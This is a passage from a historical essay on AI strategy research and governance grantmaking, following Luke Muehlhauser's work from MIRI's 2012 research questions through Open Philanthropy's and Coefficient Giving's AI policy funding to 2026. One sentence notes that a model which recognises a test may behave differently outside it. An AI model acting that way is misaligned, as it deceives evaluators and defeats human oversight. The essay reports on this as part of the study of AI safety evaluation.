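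To learn whether a large AI project could stay secret, researchers would look at the Manhattan Project, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and the Stuxnet computer worm. But historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out, so the sample leaves out the best-kept ones.

The institute also suggested using the history of mathematics to study how much an AI would gain from thinking faster. Mathematicians have recorded when conjectures were posed and solved, and one analysis found that about half are solved within a century. Further analysis might show whether progress depends more on many people working at once or on a long sequence of steps. A very fast AI would have a greater advantage if progress depends more on the sequence of steps.

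AI Impacts, the forecasting project where Grace worked, held a workshop in January 2015 on futures with several powerful AI systems or developers and no dominant one. Its organisers labelled a suggestion "concrete" if it was likely to come with a specific question and a feasible method. One concrete suggestion was to assume that AI will develop like other software and study how far ahead the leading team usually is, how often the lead changes and whether progress comes in jumps. AI Impacts referred readers to Muehlhauser's list for more ideas. In *Multipolar research questions*, Grace (2015) recommended the workshop's list to applicants for the Future of Life Institute's grants.

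MIRI used Muehlhauser's list in its *superintelligence reading group*, which discussed about half a chapter of Bostrom's book each week on Less Wrong. Almost all the projects suggested in *Superintelligence 8*, on the abilities that would give an AI power, came from the list, and it inspired some of those in *Superintelligence 5*, on the different forms superintelligence could take.

This is evidence that people found the list a useful source of ideas, but not that anyone completed the studies. The people who used it were also close to Muehlhauser. Grace had written a guide with him, he ran the institute that organised the reading group, and he had given the Future of Life Institute feedback on its survey.

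A discussion in *Superintelligence 5* shows why such studies might change beliefs only slightly. One proposed study was to find out how much faster AI would progress if many more researchers joined the field. A reader argued that adding scientists achieves almost nothing, because by his count significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said that each of his experiments had been much harder than the one before.

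Another reader listed several explanations, including bureaucracy and a failure to recognise living geniuses, and pointed out that all of them fit the facts. An observation that is about equally likely under every explanation gives little reason to favour one over another, and more observations of the same kind won't help. Researchers would need a case where the explanations predict different things, such as a field that grew quickly while it still had easy problems left.

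### Three of the questions in 2026

In 2014 MIRI published an analysis of how the world's computing power is distributed, and the Future of Life Institute included the same question in its survey. The answer for advanced AI is now much clearer. Companies train the leading models on specialised chips in large data centres, a few firms own most of this equipment, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Governments can control this supply chain far more easily than they could control millions of home computers. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. But a government can know where the chips are without knowing what people run on them, and people can run many smaller models on ordinary hardware.

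How governments would respond is only partly settled. Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models in 2023, and the European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024. The American chip controls also fit Muehlhauser's 2012 expectation that governments would race once they took human-level AI seriously. But *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also includes the question of what would lead governments to ban or nationalise AI projects. The leading developers are still private companies, and there is no international ban on superintelligence, so researchers have to study that question through comparisons with other technologies.

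Researchers have made more progress on the question in Grace and Muehlhauser's guide. AI companies and government institutes now test models for some of the abilities an AI could use to gain power, including hacking and deception. Researchers can now measure part of what such a system might do before a model is released, whereas in 2014 they could only imagine it. But they can test only for the routes to power that somebody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

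## From research questions to AI governance grants, 2015–2026

Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 as a research analyst. He studied subjects including forecasting, the social sciences and animal consciousness in his research jobs there, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*.

Muehlhauser's forecasting work took up the first question on his 2012 list, how to predict technology. In October 2015, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reviewed the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. He then examined a common reason for ignoring such forecasts, the claim that AI researchers have always promised too much.

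In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. He also judged that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been largely right in 1965 about the limits of that era's AI methods, though AI researchers hardly responded to him.

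For the study, Muehlhauser reused 65 published forecasts that contractors working with MIRI, his old institute, had collected. He found that 46 of them came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from 1990s mailing lists that included Yudkowsky, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from these forecasts, because a search through other social networks might have produced quite different ones.

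Three years later, he tried to find out how accurate forecasts tend to be over ten or more years. In 2012 he had suggested going through old predictions, and now he could pay for it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) discusses a follow-up study he commissioned from researchers who had already reviewed many old forecasts. He learned little from it. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark that right or wrong without deciding what counts as reliable.

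Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, which made them hard to score, because someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence but badly if they claimed 90. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had run studies that avoided most of these problems, but nearly all the results then available covered five years or less. The historical record therefore can't settle whether long-range forecasting works. Muehlhauser's remedy was for Open Philanthropy to keep making its own forecasts with probabilities and check them as they came due.

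### The first grants

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that would advise the US government on AI and security. Muehlhauser was the investigator for the grant, which was about 44 times what MIRI raised in 2014. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that officials too often equated technological superiority with safety, though superiority does nothing to prevent accidents. The funder also worried that it was too early to give useful advice, and that CSET might attract premature and harmful regulation. It recommended another $47 million for the centre in 2021.

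Open Philanthropy spent far less on research that resembled Muehlhauser's old questions. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* records a grant of $277,435 in 2016 for the economist Robin Hanson to analyse how AI might develop. A later grant of $100,000 paid AI Impacts to work on "strategic questions", but Longterm Wiki lists Daniel Dewey as its investigator. Muehlhauser wasn't leading the governance work in 2015, so we shouldn't assume that every grant of this kind was his.

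He explained the programme publicly in 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He began with the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it started to break up in 1991. Two American foundations funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect". The senators introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

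Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can have a very large impact, and said he wasn't calling for urgent arms control on AI. Like the reactor study, the story was chosen because it turned out well. His notes quote Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it is hard to say how much the foundations' money changed. The people involved in 1991 could also at least agree that fewer loose warheads would be better.

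AI governance had few goals as clear as that. Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the outcome of transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term covers more than superintelligence, since even a few narrow systems would qualify if they ran nuclear command and control and caused a war. A funder needs intermediate goals, such as getting a particular policy adopted, and Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether achieving one would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

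He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000.

Bostrom thought strategic analysis was especially valuable in cases like this. If a study identified the harmful cases in advance, the funder could avoid them and the average would return to 40. Identifying only half of them, with no false alarms, would raise it to 30.

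Part of Open Philanthropy's AI governance money went to research on how AI might develop and which goals would help. The rest supported training for people entering the field, advice to governments and companies, and the few goals that Muehlhauser already thought sound, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced AI system is safe. He listed 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. He gave rough shares instead of amounts, and guessed that 22 of the grants went almost entirely to governance.

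### Money without a plan

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more personal account for readers who shared his longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Open Philanthropy had struggled to spend money on AI governance as quickly as it wanted. One reason was that there were, by his estimate, only a few thousand longtermists in the world, and very few of them had the right skills. Open Philanthropy could have funded other people if it had known which goals they should pursue, but it lacked that strategic clarity. It was also hard to define research that would provide this clarity if the researchers weren't longtermists, because people approach a question differently depending on why they want the answer.

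This resembles his 2013 complaint that good strategy research is hard to buy, though he didn't refer back to it, so the connection is inferred. The difficulty of defining projects also counts against his 2014 plan to have students answer strategic questions through ordinary academic work.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, even on whether slower AI progress would be safer, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before. He advised most people to build skills and credibility for use during what he called "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. If it came this century, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060. Experience in government is useful under many strategies, so the advice made sense for people who couldn't yet choose one, though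 they would still need to gain strategic clarity before crunch time began.

One reader was surprised that people had tried to identify good intermediate goals and found it so hard. He had seen almost no public work of this kind, such as scenario planning or lists of plausible goals, and several research organisations had told him nobody was doing it. He had also found it fairly easy to identify such goals himself, one of which was to make sure that key officials were well equipped to make decisions about AI. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Some veterans thought the reader's goal wouldn't matter much. Dai had complained in 2013 that specialists kept their strategic thinking to themselves, and eight years later outsiders still couldn't check it.

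Other researchers tried to measure the disagreement. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) cited Muehlhauser's posts as their reason for sending the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people they considered knowledgeable. They received 107 responses on how people would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals.

### Twelve policy ideas

By April 2023 he was willing to name some goals himself. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) quoted his earlier uncertainty and wrote that much had changed since. ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and GPT-4 had come out the month before. Many people were asking him for policy ideas, and the politics had shifted quickly. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey thought it had a reasonable chance of leading to an extremely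 bad outcome.

Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. But he was now suggesting licences as head of Open Philanthropy's governance programme, whereas in 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried that regulation would come too early.

Muehlhauser suggested tracking the most advanced chips and requiring a licence to assemble them in large clusters, so that the government would know who could train the most capable models. Without tracking, a developer could evade other rules by training on chips it hadn't declared. He also wanted developers to report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, so that regulators could identify dangers. California now has a law of this kind, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. He also suggested a power switch for large data centres that works without a network connection,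 because attackers could interfere with a remote shutdown. As far as he knew, most data centres had no such switch.

In 2021 he had counted CSET's research on chip supply chains among the most informative work of recent years. Several of the twelve ideas rely on controlling chips, so research he had helped fund may well have shaped them, though he didn't say so.

The post also describes how analysis changed one of Muehlhauser's strategic opinions. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research. Recent analyses had persuaded him that the subsidies would probably do harm, partly by speeding up AI, though he said more analysis could change his mind again.

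The list soon reached a wider audience through Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). One critic thought the proposal for security features on chips amounted to a surveillance society for computers, would drive activity underground, and rested on fears that nobody had modelled. The surveillance charge is partly a misreading, since Muehlhauser was writing about cutting-edge chips, not home computers. The point about modelling is harder to answer, because he had published the list without most of his reasoning. He was also an unpaid board member of Anthropic at the time and held no shares in the company. He disclosed this, but the board seat still matters because licences can protect established developers from new competitors.

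### Forecasts on commission

Open Philanthropy also kept paying for forecasts. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) reported that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a much broader list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, which appeared in December 2023. The list does not show that Muehlhauser commissioned it, but it continues several of the subjects he raised in 2012.

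The list's compilers rated each question's importance from one to three stars and suggested ways to answer it, such as a forecasting tournament, a longer research project or a rough estimate. They also proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would judge how vague questions had turned out. If people trust the panel, this is a practical way to handle the vagueness that had frustrated Muehlhauser in 2019.

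Some of the easiest questions to settle were among the least important. The compilers gave only one star to the question of when, if ever, an AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They gave three stars to takeoff speed, which they defined as the time between automating 15 percent and 60 percent of the work people did in 2023. But they marked it as possibly unresolvable, since measuring automated labour might require its own research project.

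### Disputes over priorities

In 2024 Muehlhauser wrote a note to correct misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's funding. His team spent almost no time advocating particular policies. Because it was uncertain about the risks and the remedies, it spent most of its AI money on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and the people it funded often disagreed with one another. He also thought AI companies were creating enormous risks and that people criticised them too rarely.

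Open Philanthropy recommends grants funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The sharpest exchange was about policy work for conservative audiences, which Muehlhauser had called urgent and neglected. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced and had little interest in funding right-of-centre groups, and that this discouraged people from founding such groups.

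Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some of this advocacy. He disputed the 95 percent figure, especially for his own team, and said other donors had millions available. After years of searching, he had found few good enough opportunities. Both could be right, because founders who expect to be turned down won't start organisations, which leaves the funder with few to support.

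Another critic objected to the emphasis on research. He counted at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argued that good policy ideas were going to waste because nobody was presenting them to decision-makers. The best reply rests on the uncertainty that Muehlhauser described in his 2024 note. A funder that doesn't know which policies would help has reason to pay for research and training first, but that reason weakens as the funder becomes surer of its goals.

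Ben Smith, a co-founder of the news site Semafor, raised with the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, the broader complaint that the organisation neglects American democracy while giving to unusual causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger replied that it does spend on the United States, but that problems elsewhere get less attention from other donors. MIRI had used similar reasoning when it left strategy research to Oxford.

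### A shortage of grantmakers

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 doubts about regulation and then described how the funder's approach had developed. The funder now supports three kinds of work: revealing what AI systems can do, safeguarding against the worst risks, and training people and institutions to respond. The first includes strategic analysis and forecasts of takeoff speed. Berger and Oehlsen still saw substantial uncertainty, and the funder had supported groups whose papers gave opposing evidence on whether language models help people make biological weapons.

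In 2021 Muehlhauser hadn't known which goals to fund, but by 2025 he had a list of them and couldn't find people to pursue them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, posted under his username, lukeprog (2025), he wrote that most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project behind them. His examples included better incident reporting and technology to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

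Muehlhauser's answer was "active grantmaking", in which staff design a project to fill a gap, find a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than judging applications. The funder, Coefficient Giving, had also been inviting applications. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and included strategic analysis among the eligible subjects. By May, Muehlhauser's side of the organisation had closed a call for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking.

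By 2025, the amounts were much larger. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety through 226 grants that year and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. In May 2026, lukeprog (2026) estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

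A reader doubted this because he could name five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use immediately. Muehlhauser answered that some grantees want to rely less on a single funder, that some extra spending would do good but less than the alternatives, and that his staff couldn't reassess every grantee every few months. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time on strategy for particular areas, such as information security, and on creating organisations to carry it out. His team was therefore doing some strategy research itself, and the immediate use for it was grantmaking.

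In July 2026 Muehlhauser handed over his work on US AI policy to Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced the change, and Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney to take over this work. Muehlhauser renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". It may still make some American grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them.

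Muehlhauser wrote in 2023 that the world needed global regulation of AI, but that he hadn't seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round for his team included a China specialist to support useful cooperation between China and the West.
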